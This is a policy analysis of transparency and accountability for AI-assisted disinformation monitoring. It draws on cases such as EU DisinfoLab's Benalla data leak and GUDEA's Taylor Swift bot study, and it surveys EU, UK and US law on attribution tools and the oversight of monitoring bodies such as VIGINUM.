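A unit can disclose that it used AI, how its method works and how often it errs, the evidence for a particular finding, and what happened as a result. It may owe these disclosures to the public, outside researchers, an oversight body cleared to read secret material, and the people or outlets it names.

Suppose a government unit in Latvia concludes with high confidence that a Moscow marketing firm ran 60 fake accounts against a candidate for mayor, and paid a small local news site to join in. A language model translated and grouped the posts. The news site shares a tracking code with one of the firm's websites, its articles appeared within minutes of the fake accounts' posts, and an informant has described the payment.

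| | The public | Outside researchers | Cleared oversight body | The site's owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | A language model translated and grouped the posts, and analysts checked the results | The model, its version and its instructions | The supplier, the contract and who else can see the data | Whether software or a person first picked out her site |
| Method and errors | How many flags in a hundred are wrong | Definitions, test data and error rates by language | Exact thresholds and tests that went badly | How often the method is wrong about small Latvian news sites |
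| Evidence | The tracking code, the timing, and a note that some evidence is secret | The posts, with codes in place of account names | The informant's account of the payment | The articles and dates in question, before publication |
| What happened next | How many accounts the platform removed | When it removed each one | Every request to a platform or ministry, including refusals | Who received her name, and how to object |

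Very few people could have known about the payment, so publishing its date and amount might identify the informant. But if nobody outside the unit reads the informant's account, the unit could pass off a rumour as evidence. The oversight body can check the account on everyone else's behalf.

The owner needs fewer statistics and more detail about her own case. Perhaps the same freelancer built her site and the firm's, and reused a tracking code. The unit may never learn this unless it asks her. But if she was working for the firm, a warning gives her time to delete evidence, so the unit should save copies before contacting her and give her a short deadline to reply.

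Disclosing what happened next matters most to people who suspect monitors of censorship. Critics have already accused Britain's new National Centre for Information Defence of it. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), a newsletter from a Belgian nonprofit that studies disinformation, notes calls for the government to spell out what the centre will and won't do.

### Four arguments for secrecy

Monitors often argue against disclosing details because adversaries will adapt. The argument holds only if operators read the reports, the details reveal what gave them away, they can easily change it, and the campaigns missed as a result would do more harm than the errors outsiders would have caught. Professional operators surely do read the reports, but some giveaways are much easier to change than others. Hiding a bank transfer is harder than spreading posts over several hours, which takes almost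 no effort and defeated the timing detector in the Telegram experiment.

The argument therefore justifies withholding exact thresholds and clues from open investigations, at least while they are in use. It does not justify withholding the general method, since researchers have already published most current methods. An overall error rate also gives operators little help, but a figure showing that a unit misses most campaigns in Hungarian would help anyone planning one. The unit could share that figure with researchers under a confidentiality agreement.

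Secrecy can also protect sources. This argument is very strong when evidence came from an informant or an interception and publishing it would reveal the source, then harm that source or cut off its information. But the argument covers only the evidence from that source. Much monitoring is open-source investigation, which Di Salvo (2026), in *Turning OSINV inside the machine*, defines as using publicly available digital material to investigate events and verify claims. It has no informant to expose. When a finding does depend on secret evidence, the unit can state its confidence both with and without that evidence. In the Latvian case, confidence might be moderate on the public evidence alone and high with the informant's account. Readers could then see how much they have to take on trust.

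A third argument against disclosure, that it harms private people, is a reason to withhold names and posts from the general public. The data usually identify individuals, some of them innocent, whom readers may punish, and nobody can recall a file once others have copied it. The unit can still publish its method. Nor does the argument justify refusing people their own records, and a unit that cites privacy when someone asks why it flagged them is mainly protecting itself.

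Vendors also argue that their methods are trade secrets, which cost money to develop and which rivals could copy. They are wrong to claim that outsiders cannot check a method without the details rivals would copy. A vendor can publish its definitions, a description of its sample and the results of an independent test without releasing any code. If a researcher needs more, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers a sensible model. A platform that objects to a data request because of trade secrets has to propose another way to meet the researcher's needs.

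### The Benalla study

EU DisinfoLab exposed thousands of people's political views when it tried to let others check one of its studies. In July 2018, Le Monde identified Alexandre Benalla, an aide to President Macron, as the man striking a protester in a video. The scandal produced a huge number of tweets, many from a small group of very active accounts, and EU DisinfoLab investigated whether this was ordinary activism or whether disinformation had inflated it. The Belgian data protection authority's ruling on the case, *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (Autorité de protection des données, 2022), reports that the study used data on 55,000 Twitter users and sorted more than 3,300 accounts into four political groups.

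Critics attacked EU DisinfoLab's study before it was finished, and some asked for the sources to test its hypothesis. On 5 August, Nicolas Vanderbiest, the volunteer researcher who did much of the analysis, tweeted a link to the classified accounts and the raw data. EU DisinfoLab posted its own files on 7 August and published the study on 8 August. It said it wanted everything to be verifiable.

The files showed people's Twitter names, which were sometimes their real names. Some files included profile descriptions that mentioned the user's religion or sexual orientation. One file labelled people as friendly to Russia. Some labels were wrong because overlaps between the groups had put "some false positives" in the left-wing group. The French and Belgian authorities received more than 240 complaints.

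The Belgian authority accepted that inviting scrutiny and answering critics were legitimate aims, but found that EU DisinfoLab could have achieved them with less harm. It could have replaced the names with codes, removed the profile descriptions and approved each request for access separately, under a confidentiality agreement. According to the study, only interested researchers and accredited journalists would get the raw data, yet anyone could open the links.

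In January 2022, the authority reprimanded both parties and fined EU DisinfoLab €2,700 and Vanderbiest €1,200. It had originally proposed no fines, but its French counterpart objected. EU DisinfoLab's fine also covered failures in preparing the study, such as not assessing the risks beforehand. The authority kept the amounts low partly because the parties were a small nonprofit and an individual. Both had apologised, and EU DisinfoLab had destroyed the data under a bailiff's supervision, but copies were still circulating online.

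Two of the arguments for secrecy are weak here, because the public tweets about a French scandal involved no secret informant and contained little that a foreign operator could learn from. But harm to private people was a decisive reason not to publish the raw files. EU DisinfoLab had collected the tweets with commercial software called Visibrain. On trade secrets, the authority wondered whether the raw data would have been needed if vendors had been more open about how such tools worked. It suggested that an explanation might have answered at least some of the critics, but did not base its ruling on this point.

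An explanation of Visibrain would probably not have satisfied someone who thought the study had put people in the wrong groups, because checking the groupings means looking at individual accounts. EU DisinfoLab could have given the public its sorting rules, the totals and the results of checking a few hundred labels by hand. Researchers could have seen coded records under an agreement, but the records would have had to leave out the tweets' text, since anyone can search for a sentence and find out who posted it. Any user could have asked for their own label.

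In October 2018, Twitter released the posts it attributed to the Internet Research Agency. The public version used codes in place of names for accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, and researchers could apply for the full data. The codes also protected the owners of any smaller accounts that Twitter had included by mistake.

### Bot claims without a published method

Commercial firms more often publish too little. In December 2025, Rolling Stone reported on a study by GUDEA, a start-up that tracks how damaging claims spread online. After Taylor Swift released an album that October, some people accused her of hiding Nazi imagery in her work or secretly supporting Donald Trump. According to Rolling Stone India, GUDEA concluded that 3.77% of the accounts it studied had driven 28% of the conversation about Swift and the album over two weeks. The Jewish Chronicle reported that "inauthentic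 users", meaning bots, had created the story that she was a Nazi.

GUDEA's own claims were narrower. The firm counted accounts as inauthentic if they distorted the conversation, for example by posting automatically, repeating identical messages at scale or coordinating with others, so an inauthentic account was not necessarily a bot. It also found that most users behaved normally and that criticism of Swift's use of African American Vernacular English was authentic. Many of her critics still felt the firm had dismissed them as bots.

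*A vague study on Nazi bots created chaos*, an article from The Verge reposted by Digitpatrox, reports that GUDEA gave no detailed methodology, breakdown by platform or sample posts, and revealed little about how it chose its data or which statistical tests it ran.

The published totals allow a rough check. GUDEA analysed 24,679 posts from 18,213 users, so the 3.77% it flagged is about 687 accounts. If "conversation" means posts, these accounts wrote about 6,900, or ten each in two weeks, while everyone else wrote about one each. Ten posts about a new album is not many for a devoted fan. GUDEA may have had better reasons to flag these accounts, but readers can't tell, and they can't estimate how many flags were mistakes. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary users, like the one in the earlier example, would have flagged about 350 of them, roughly half of the 687.

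GUDEA's chief executive, Keith Presley, replied that the firm had produced the report independently and had studied how content spreads, without judging whether it was true. He said GUDEA used deep learning to find patterns and generative AI only to interpret the results. In IBTimes UK's *Taylor Swift Smear Campaign Probe*, the firm adds that Swift was never a client and that its method "relies on widely accepted techniques", such as mapping networks and grouping accounts by when they were created. The firm keeps its findings for paying clients confidential.

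This reply addresses who paid for the study and how the firm used AI, but omits the rule for flagging accounts and any error rate. If the techniques are widely accepted, explaining how GUDEA applied them would reveal little to rivals. The finding may still be correct. Jessica Maddox, a social media researcher at the University of Georgia and openly a Swift fan, criticised the gaps in the report but thought the burst of similar posts across platforms looked inauthentic.

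In the Benalla case, the Belgian authority said that a journalist may cite a tool such as Visibrain without explaining how it works, but that scientific work requires more openness about the method. GUDEA calls its report "independent research", so it seems fair to hold the report to the scientific standard.

Error rates can change the meaning of a headline figure completely. Before the November 2026 US elections, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported a company's analysis of the race for governor of Georgia. During periods that included debate week, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts the company classified as inauthentic. Suppose its software catches 90% of inauthentic replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of genuine ones. If *p* is the true inauthentic share, then

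0.25 = 0.9*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)

*p* is about 26% if *f* is 2%, but only about 7% if *f* is 20%. A viewer who hears "one in four" needs to know *f* to tell which value of *p* is closer to the truth.

The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, advises investigators to explain their methods and their methods' weaknesses. Editors are well placed to insist on this because a small firm wants the publicity. GUDEA offered Rolling Stone the story as an exclusive, and the magazine could have made publication conditional on seeing the definition, the sample and a hand-checked set of flagged accounts.

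### Why outsiders often cannot check

A published method is of limited use to people who cannot get the posts. The researchers who exposed Botometer's errors had to collect data on thousands of Twitter accounts. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. DiResta points out that when people claimed strikes on Yandex had silenced Russian bots, much of the apparent support came from anecdotes about how social media felt. Takedowns also make checking harder, because the posts disappear along with the accounts.

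*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* describes two ways that Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers get data from the largest platforms and search engines. Paragraph 12 requires platforms to share data that is already public on their sites, in real time if possible. In the first year, researchers encountered inconsistent application forms, platforms that stalled and poor-quality data. Paragraph 4 allows researchers vetted by a national regulator to request data that the public cannot see.

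To qualify for vetting, researchers must belong to a research institution, study the systemic risks the law covers or platforms' efforts to reduce them, and promise to publish their results free of charge, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, also tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to consider first whether public data would be enough.

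DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that requested TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day applications opened. The team applied through the Dutch regulator and heard back almost four months later, on 19 February, from the Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok. The application had failed on five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers or adequately explained their independence from commercial interests. Two members had taken part in a pilot project on data access, so less experienced applicants may find the process even harder.

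By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests for Big Tech data, but none had obtained any (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). A European Commission official said the process was improving. On 19 May, the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help get the first requests started (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*).

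Progress was still slow in the autumn. In October, EU DisinfoLab reported that AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, blamed slow regulators and resistant platforms for stalling its requests. AlgorithmWatch wants regulators to prioritise requests and act against platforms that break the rules. The Commission showed it can do so when it fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data.

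Vetted access may become valuable for long studies of how platforms handle influence operations, but a four-month wait for a refusal is too long to check an accusation made three weeks before an election. A newspaper or an accused blogger would also usually not qualify. Monitors who want others to check their findings should therefore save the posts they relied on and arrange controlled access themselves.

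### What companies disclose in their threat reports

Platforms and AI laboratories hold data that nobody else has, so their threat reports may be the only detailed account of a campaign. Google's quarterly bulletins are most precise about what the company did, but they give little of the evidence for linking channels to a country, so readers cannot judge whether the link is right. Meta says more about how operators behave, but readers cannot see the internal data behind its attributions.

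OpenAI explains more of its reasoning, including why it sometimes does not link two operations. In August 2026, it exposed a pro-Russian operation behind a fake research institute that claimed to be Israeli. The institute published stolen articles and claimed links to thinkers such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, as Ginzburg reported on the Israeli news site ynet (*OpenAI חשפה*, 2026).

Outsiders can check some of this themselves by comparing the articles with the originals or asking Fukuyama, but they need OpenAI's help to check any part of the attribution that depends on what the operators typed into ChatGPT. Releasing whole conversations could expose far more about a wrongly accused user than the Benalla files did, so AI laboratories have a good reason to publish only excerpts.

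Microsoft has explained its attribution method more fully than most companies have. In its attribution paper, it commits its analysts to using words such as "probably" and "likely". Most of their attributions rely only on public sources, so outsiders could in principle repeat the work. But Microsoft gives no figure for how often its attributions have turned out to be wrong, and companies' threat reports seldom include one.

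A company could let a few outside researchers examine a random sample of its past attributions under a confidentiality agreement. They would judge each case from the evidence, without seeing the company's conclusion, and publish how often they agreed with it. The sample should include cases in which the company suspected a government but decided not to name it, because those cases would help show whether it treats all governments alike.

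## What the law already requires

No EU-wide law deals specifically with AI that attributes influence campaigns. The legal duties of an organisation that monitors disinformation therefore depend on who it is, what it does with a finding and whose data it uses. Suppose a company sells a tool that groups posts by narrative, links accounts that behave alike and scores each account from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to belong to an influence operation. A police force, a foreign ministry and a charity all buy it.

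The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, regulates these tools as products. It bans a few uses, such as predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. It sets detailed requirements for a list of high-risk uses and few for most others.

### The national security exclusion

Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the Act, whatever type of organisation uses it. A private contractor that runs the tool only for an intelligence agency is therefore also exempt.

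Because of the word "exclusively", the Act applies when an intelligence agency lends its tool to detectives for a fraud case. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool sold to both police and intelligence agencies can also be high-risk. Its maker must then meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but the intelligence agency has no duties as a deployer (the organisation using the system).

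It is less clear whether work against foreign propaganda counts as national security. A ministry could reasonably say it does when a hostile state targets an election. It would have more trouble claiming that national security was the tool's exclusive purpose if the same unit also used it to write public reports and train journalists.

*The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's national security exclusion in Article 2(3) contravenes earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security. The EU Court of Justice took a narrower view of such exclusions in *Privacy International* in 2020, when it held that EU privacy law applied to phone companies that had to pass customers' data to British security agencies, even though the purpose was national security. A private monitoring contractor's exemption from the Act might therefore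 be less secure than Article 2(3) suggests.

### Is a monitoring tool high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists all the high-risk uses relevant here. Disinformation monitoring is not on the list, but two entries come close to covering it.

Point 6(e) covers AI that police use to profile people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour, reliability or similar characteristics. One of the European Commission's examples is a program that monitors online posts and uses sentiment, posting patterns and networks to flag possible extremists. This would also be a fair description of the tool in this report's example, except that the tool flags possible members of an influence operation.

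Counting how often a narrative appears is not profiling if it uses no personal data. The draft also excludes software that links reports of crimes probably committed by the same unknown offender. By analogy, police software that grouped incidents into an Information Manipulation Set would probably not be high-risk, as long as it did not score individuals.

For point 6(e) to apply, police must also suspect a crime, such as threats or illegal campaign funding. Most foreign information manipulation is legal, so the point doesn't cover a police analyst who examines it without suspecting a crime.

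Point 8(b) covers AI intended to influence an election or how people vote, if people are directly exposed to its output. The Commission would exclude tools that only collect, analyse and present information objectively. It considers election interference a matter for other laws, such as the Digital Services Act. A monitoring tool is therefore unlikely to be high-risk under this point, even if its findings change some votes.

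A platform that used the scores to show voters fewer posts from suspicious accounts would be a harder case. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) asks the Commission to put systems tuned to amplify or suppress electoral content explicitly in scope. This seems sensible, because a false positive in such a system could silence someone during a campaign.

The maker of a listed system can exempt it if it does only minor work, such as sorting documents before a person assesses them, and does not profile people. The European Commission says a tool's classification does not change if its maker adds a human reviewer or splits it into several AI agents whose combined output influences a decision about someone. Makers must still register systems that they exempt, though with less information than before, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

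The European Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026. It acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that even the final version will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What follows from the label, and when

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must build it to record events automatically and must give deployers instructions that include its accuracy and known limits. Article 14 also requires that the design let people understand the output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system. The Act requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, and not for naming someone as a foreign agent. This rule has exceptions for police.

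According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that its maker has not registered. Police systems go into a non-public part of the registration database.

Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, as VDE, a German engineering association, notes in its summary of the Act. A good assessment of the monitoring tool would cover who might be wrongly flagged and how they could complain.

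When a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An explanation would be valuable to someone accused of running fake accounts, but other laws can restrict this right, and a suspect may not know to ask for one. Deployers must normally tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but police follow separate data protection rules that let them delay or withhold this information to protect an investigation.

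None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III. The main reason was a lack of technical standards that makers could follow to show compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard by October 2026.

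The Omnibus also softened a duty that applies to almost every deployer. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. A monitoring unit could comply with a short course, which would do little to help its analysts catch the software's mistakes.

Under Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, an organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception is reasonable, but the Act doesn't define how thorough the review must be, so an editor who only skims a model's draft accusation might meet the requirement.

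### A police force, a ministry and a charity

The table shows how the rules would apply from December 2027 if each buyer had a version of the tool made for its own purpose.

| | Police investigating a crime | Foreign ministry exposing a campaign | Charity publishing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the AI Act | Yes, because it profiles suspects | No, with or without the national security exclusion | No, unless it works on behalf of police |
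| Logs | At least six months | No duty under the Act | No duty under the Act |
| Human oversight | Trained people with authority to override | No duty under the Act | No duty under the Act |
| Rights impact assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Right to an explanation under the Act | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |
| Main data protection law | Law Enforcement Directive | GDPR, unless an exclusion applies | GDPR, perhaps with research or journalism exemptions |

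Police have the most legal duties, although they usually have to convince a prosecutor and a court before anyone is punished. The ministry and the charity have fewer duties, but they can publish a name within hours.

The charity's position would change if detectives asked it to look into particular accounts. Under the European Commission's draft, a private organisation acts on behalf of police when they delegate work to it or request its support in specific cases, but not when it volunteers information. A charity that sends police a monthly list is therefore outside point 6, but one that answers their questions about three people on the list may fall within it.

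The answer would be less clear if all three bought the same product. Classification depends on the purpose the maker intended, so a tool sold to police for profiling is a high-risk system whoever buys it. Article 26, read literally, would then give the charity duties too. A maker can avoid this by selling separate versions. Police who bought the charity's version and used it for profiling would still be subject to the rules, because a deployer who uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose takes on the maker's duties as well as its own.

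### Public posts are still personal data

Data protection law covers far more monitoring than the AI Act's high-risk rules do, and it already applies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information about an identifiable person is personal data even if that person posted it publicly. Political opinions have special protection, so an organisation may use them only on certain grounds.

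Monitoring tools routinely infer people's political opinions. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can have special protection if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that this protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. If software wrongly labels a Dutch pensioner "pro-Kremlin", the label is still protected information about her politics.

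One of the grounds is that the person has "manifestly made public" the data. This probably covers her public post about Ukrainian corruption, but it is much weaker support for the label, because she never said that she supported the Kremlin. A careful unit would look for another ground, such as research or a substantial public interest, both of which require a basis in EU or national law. A public authority also needs a legal basis for its task. France gave its monitoring agency one by decree.

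Under the GDPR, organisations that collect personal data from other sources must normally tell the people concerned within a month, or by the time they first pass the data to someone else. A small charity could not realistically write to 55,000 Twitter users, and the GDPR makes an exception where giving notice would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of using the data. The charity still has to protect people in other ways, for example by publishing a notice that explains what it collects and how to object. It can justify the exception much more easily for 55,000 people in a dataset than for one person it is about to name.

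Research and journalism have further exemptions, but they vary by country. The Court of Justice reads journalism broadly. In *Buivids* (2019), it held that a man who filmed Latvian police officers and put the video on YouTube might qualify for the journalism exemption if his sole aim was to inform the public. By the same reasoning, a charity that publishes an investigation has a good claim to the exemption, but a company that sells a confidential list of suspicious accounts does not. Researchers who qualify for an exemption must still protect the people in their files, as the Belgian fines over the Benalla study showed.

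The Law Enforcement Directive replaces the GDPR for police. Police may use data about people's political opinions only when strictly necessary. They must also, as far as possible, distinguish data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. This second rule is especially relevant to attribution, because a database can hold both kinds of data in the same column. For example, "these accounts posted the same link within a minute" is a fact, while "this man works for Russia" is an assessment.

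The GDPR may not apply to a foreign ministry's activities that safeguard national security or carry out the EU's common foreign and security policy. The Court of Justice interprets the national security exception strictly, so it may not cover all of a ministry's monitoring.

EU institutions have their own data protection law, Regulation 2018/1725, which resembles the GDPR but has no equivalent of its journalism exemption. EU staff who name outlets on EUvsDisinfo therefore cannot claim that exemption. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about coded comments that an EU body had sent to a consultancy. It held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, but that the body that collected the data must still tell the people they describe who will receive them. A unit that gives researchers coded account records should therefore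 say so in its public notice.

The Digital Omnibus also made it easier to test for political bias. Makers and deployers of many more AI systems may now use specially protected data to detect and correct bias, if strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. A monitor could use such data to check whether its detector wrongly flags one side of a conflict more often, as the detectors in the Telegram experiment did.

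### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A monitoring company might argue that it only supplies a score and makes no decisions. The German credit agency SCHUFA made much the same argument after a bank refused a woman a loan because of her credit score.

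In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when making, performing or ending a contract. The Court relied on the finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise, the agency could have denied making a decision, and the bank could have said it did not know how the score worked.

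An attribution score could meet this test. Suppose the company sends a platform a list of scored accounts, and the platform closes 97 of every 100 that score above 0.9 without examining them. The score is a form of profiling, and nobody has checked it. Closing an account ends a contract, and it also significantly affects a journalist or a small business. The company would need one of the narrow grounds that Article 22 allows, and it would usually have to let people challenge the result and have a person review it. If the score relied on political opinions, the grounds would be narrower still.

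The case is much weaker if the platform investigates each account with its own log-in data. A high removal rate doesn't show whether it did so. Instagram removed nearly all the accounts that Indicator reported, but it may have checked them itself and agreed.

Article 22 would also not apply if an analyst genuinely reviewed every score before the list went out. European data protection authorities have said that token human involvement does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The analyst who approved 2,000 recommendations without opening the files would probably not meet this standard.

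The judgment is harder to apply to publication. If a newspaper prints the score and readers stop trusting the journalist, the harm may be greater than losing an account, but nobody has ended a contract. Article 22 does not require a contract, so a court could extend the judgment's reasoning to publication, though none is known to have done so for an attribution.

### What an explanation has to contain

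People subject to such a decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually used to reach that person's result. A complex formula is not enough. The company might meet this requirement by explaining how different personal data would have changed the result. For an attribution score, this could mean telling someone that she scored 0.93 mainly because 31 of her 40 posts appeared within a minute of posts from known fake accounts, and that she would have scored 0.4 if those 31 posts had appeared an hour later.

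A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. This leaves monitoring companies with little excuse for refusing to give any explanation. But the ruling concerns automated decisions about individuals, so it does not give a researcher or a rival firm the right to inspect the method.

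### When a platform acts on an attribution

When a platform closes the account of a user in the EU or hides their posts, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to give the user a specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, whether the platform used automated means and how to appeal. Deceptive, high-volume commercial content is exempt. This exception would cover a network of fake accounts selling watches, but a political campaign is not commercial merely because it uses fake accounts.

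The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's decision on the complaint, and the platform may not rely on automated means alone. The user can also go to court or take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding. The smallest platforms are exempt from the complaint rules.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, challenged X under both the DSA and the GDPR. In 2023, X had made his account harder to find after its software flagged a post about an EU proposal to combat child abuse material. The Amsterdam District Court ruled in July 2024 that X had not explained the restriction properly and that the automated measure had affected him significantly. X had restricted the account without closing it, so the ruling supports people whose posts a platform quietly hides because of an attribution.

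These rights are less useful against the monitor that supplied the attribution. The platform has to tell the user who reported them only where strictly necessary, and it can cite "inauthentic behaviour" as the rule they broke. If it reverses the decision, it doesn't have to tell the ministry that sent the list, and the ministry doesn't have to correct its own files as a result.

### Britain, the United States and the Council of Europe

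Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly. Software that helped officials choose which accounts to report to platforms should qualify, but a dashboard that only counted narratives might not. The requirement is government policy rather than a statute, and departments can withhold information for reasons such as national security.

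British law on automated decisions is now looser than the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions if people can learn about them, comment on them, contest them and get human intervention. It defines a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement". Decisions that use political opinions still face stricter limits, which would often cover an attribution score.

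In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, train operators, ensure human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems. A tool that helped freeze someone's assets could be subject to these requirements in one agency and exempt in another, depending on whether it ran on a national security system.

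The Privacy Act of 1974, an older American law, may restrict monitoring more. It generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, including free speech. Exceptions apply when a statute or the person authorises the record, or when the record is part of an authorised law enforcement activity. An agency that stored Americans' posts because they matched a Russian narrative would need one of these exceptions. The Act does not bind a private monitoring firm working for a private client.

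The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is broader but less precise. States that ratify it must ensure transparency, oversight, accountability and remedies when public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI in ways that affect human rights. They can choose how to address the use of AI by other private companies. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security interests, but those activities must still respect international human rights law. The convention also requires states to protect democratic processes, and a government could cite this duty to justify monitoring as well as to limit it.

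### What the laws leave out

None of these laws requires an organisation to reach a set level of confidence before it publicly links someone to a foreign state. People can sue for defamation afterwards, but lawsuits are slow and expensive, and a suit against a foreign or international body may fail before a judge looks at the evidence. The EU bodies disputed the Amsterdam court's jurisdiction when the Dutch publishers sued over EUvsDisinfo.

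Companies also have fewer rights than people, because the GDPR protects individuals. The publisher of De Gelderlander could not use it to demand an explanation of a score for the newspaper, although a blogger who did the same work alone could. This leaves small news companies with little protection, even though monitors often classify outlets rather than individuals.

Even a person with full rights has to know when to use them. If a ministry privately sends a website's score to an advertising company, and the company stops buying space on the site, the owner may see only a fall in income. A regulator could look for such cases without waiting for a complaint, but it would first have to know that such scores existed.

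From December 2027, the maker will have to tell police how accurate their version is, but it can sell the charity's version without any accuracy figures. A charity or ministry can use its contract to require the same instructions, logs and test results that the police will get. The extra cost should be small, since the maker has to produce them for the police anyway.

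## Who holds monitoring bodies to account

Accuracy figures and logs help a wrongly accused person only if someone has the power to demand them and act on them. A monitoring unit is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Publishing an annual report does not make the unit accountable if none of the report's readers can act on it.

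Private monitors answer mostly to their clients and the courts. Public units need closer supervision, because a ministry's accusation carries official weight and a government may benefit when its critics look like foreign agents. The table compares four public arrangements.

| | Mandate | Limits on data | Outside scrutiny | Options for a wronged person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: VIGINUM | Decree covering foreign, deceptive campaigns | Public posts only, with a deadline for deletion | Ethics committee, data protection authority, parliament, courts | Complain to the data protection authority or go to court |
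| Netherlands: Land Information Manoeuvre Centre | None that allowed it to monitor citizens | General data protection law | In practice, the press | Very few while the work was secret |
| Britain: Counter Disinformation Unit and its successor | Set by ministers | General data protection law | Parliament, information commissioner | Request their own data, then complain |
| United States: Global Engagement Center | Act of Congress covering foreign propaganda | Privacy Act | Congress, inspector general, courts | Sue, if they could prove that it had harmed them |

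None of the four is known to have published a regular count of its own mistakes.

### France's narrow mandate

VIGINUM belongs to the secretariat that coordinates defence and security policy for the French prime minister. Under its founding decree of July 2021, an operation falls within its remit only if it meets four criteria. A foreign state or group must be involved, directly or indirectly. The content must be manifestly inaccurate or misleading. Someone must be spreading it artificially, deliberately and on a massive scale, or trying to. The content must also be capable of harming the nation's fundamental interests. A witness told an earlier inquiry by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the Conseil d'État and the data protection authority, CNIL, had made sure the scheme was precise and respected individual liberties. The Conseil d'État is both the government's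 legal adviser and France's highest administrative court.

Nicolas Roche, who runs the secretariat, told deputies in March 2026 that VIGINUM is not a "ministry of truth", according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026). Its analysts study the infrastructure behind a campaign more than the content. This priority is sensible, but the second criterion still requires someone to decide that a claim is manifestly wrong. Roche acknowledged the criterion and called it minor.

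In December 2021, after CNIL had given an opinion, the government issued a second decree allowing VIGINUM to collect personal data automatically. In its activity report for 2024, VIGINUM (2025) describes the limits that applied at the time. Analysts could collect public posts from 16 named platforms, each with more than five million visitors a month in France. They could not enter closed groups, read private messages or use facial recognition, and they had to delete the data within four months.

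An ethics and scientific committee receives all of VIGINUM's analyses, can make recommendations and publishes a yearly report. At the end of 2024 its eight members included a member of the Conseil d'État, two journalists, an ambassador and a computer scientist. Its access to the analyses makes this better scrutiny than most monitoring units get. But the committee is attached to the same secretariat that runs VIGINUM, and one member was also deputy head of the interior ministry's cyber command. Recommendations are also a weak way to hold VIGINUM to account, and advising it is a different job from deciding complaints by people it has named.

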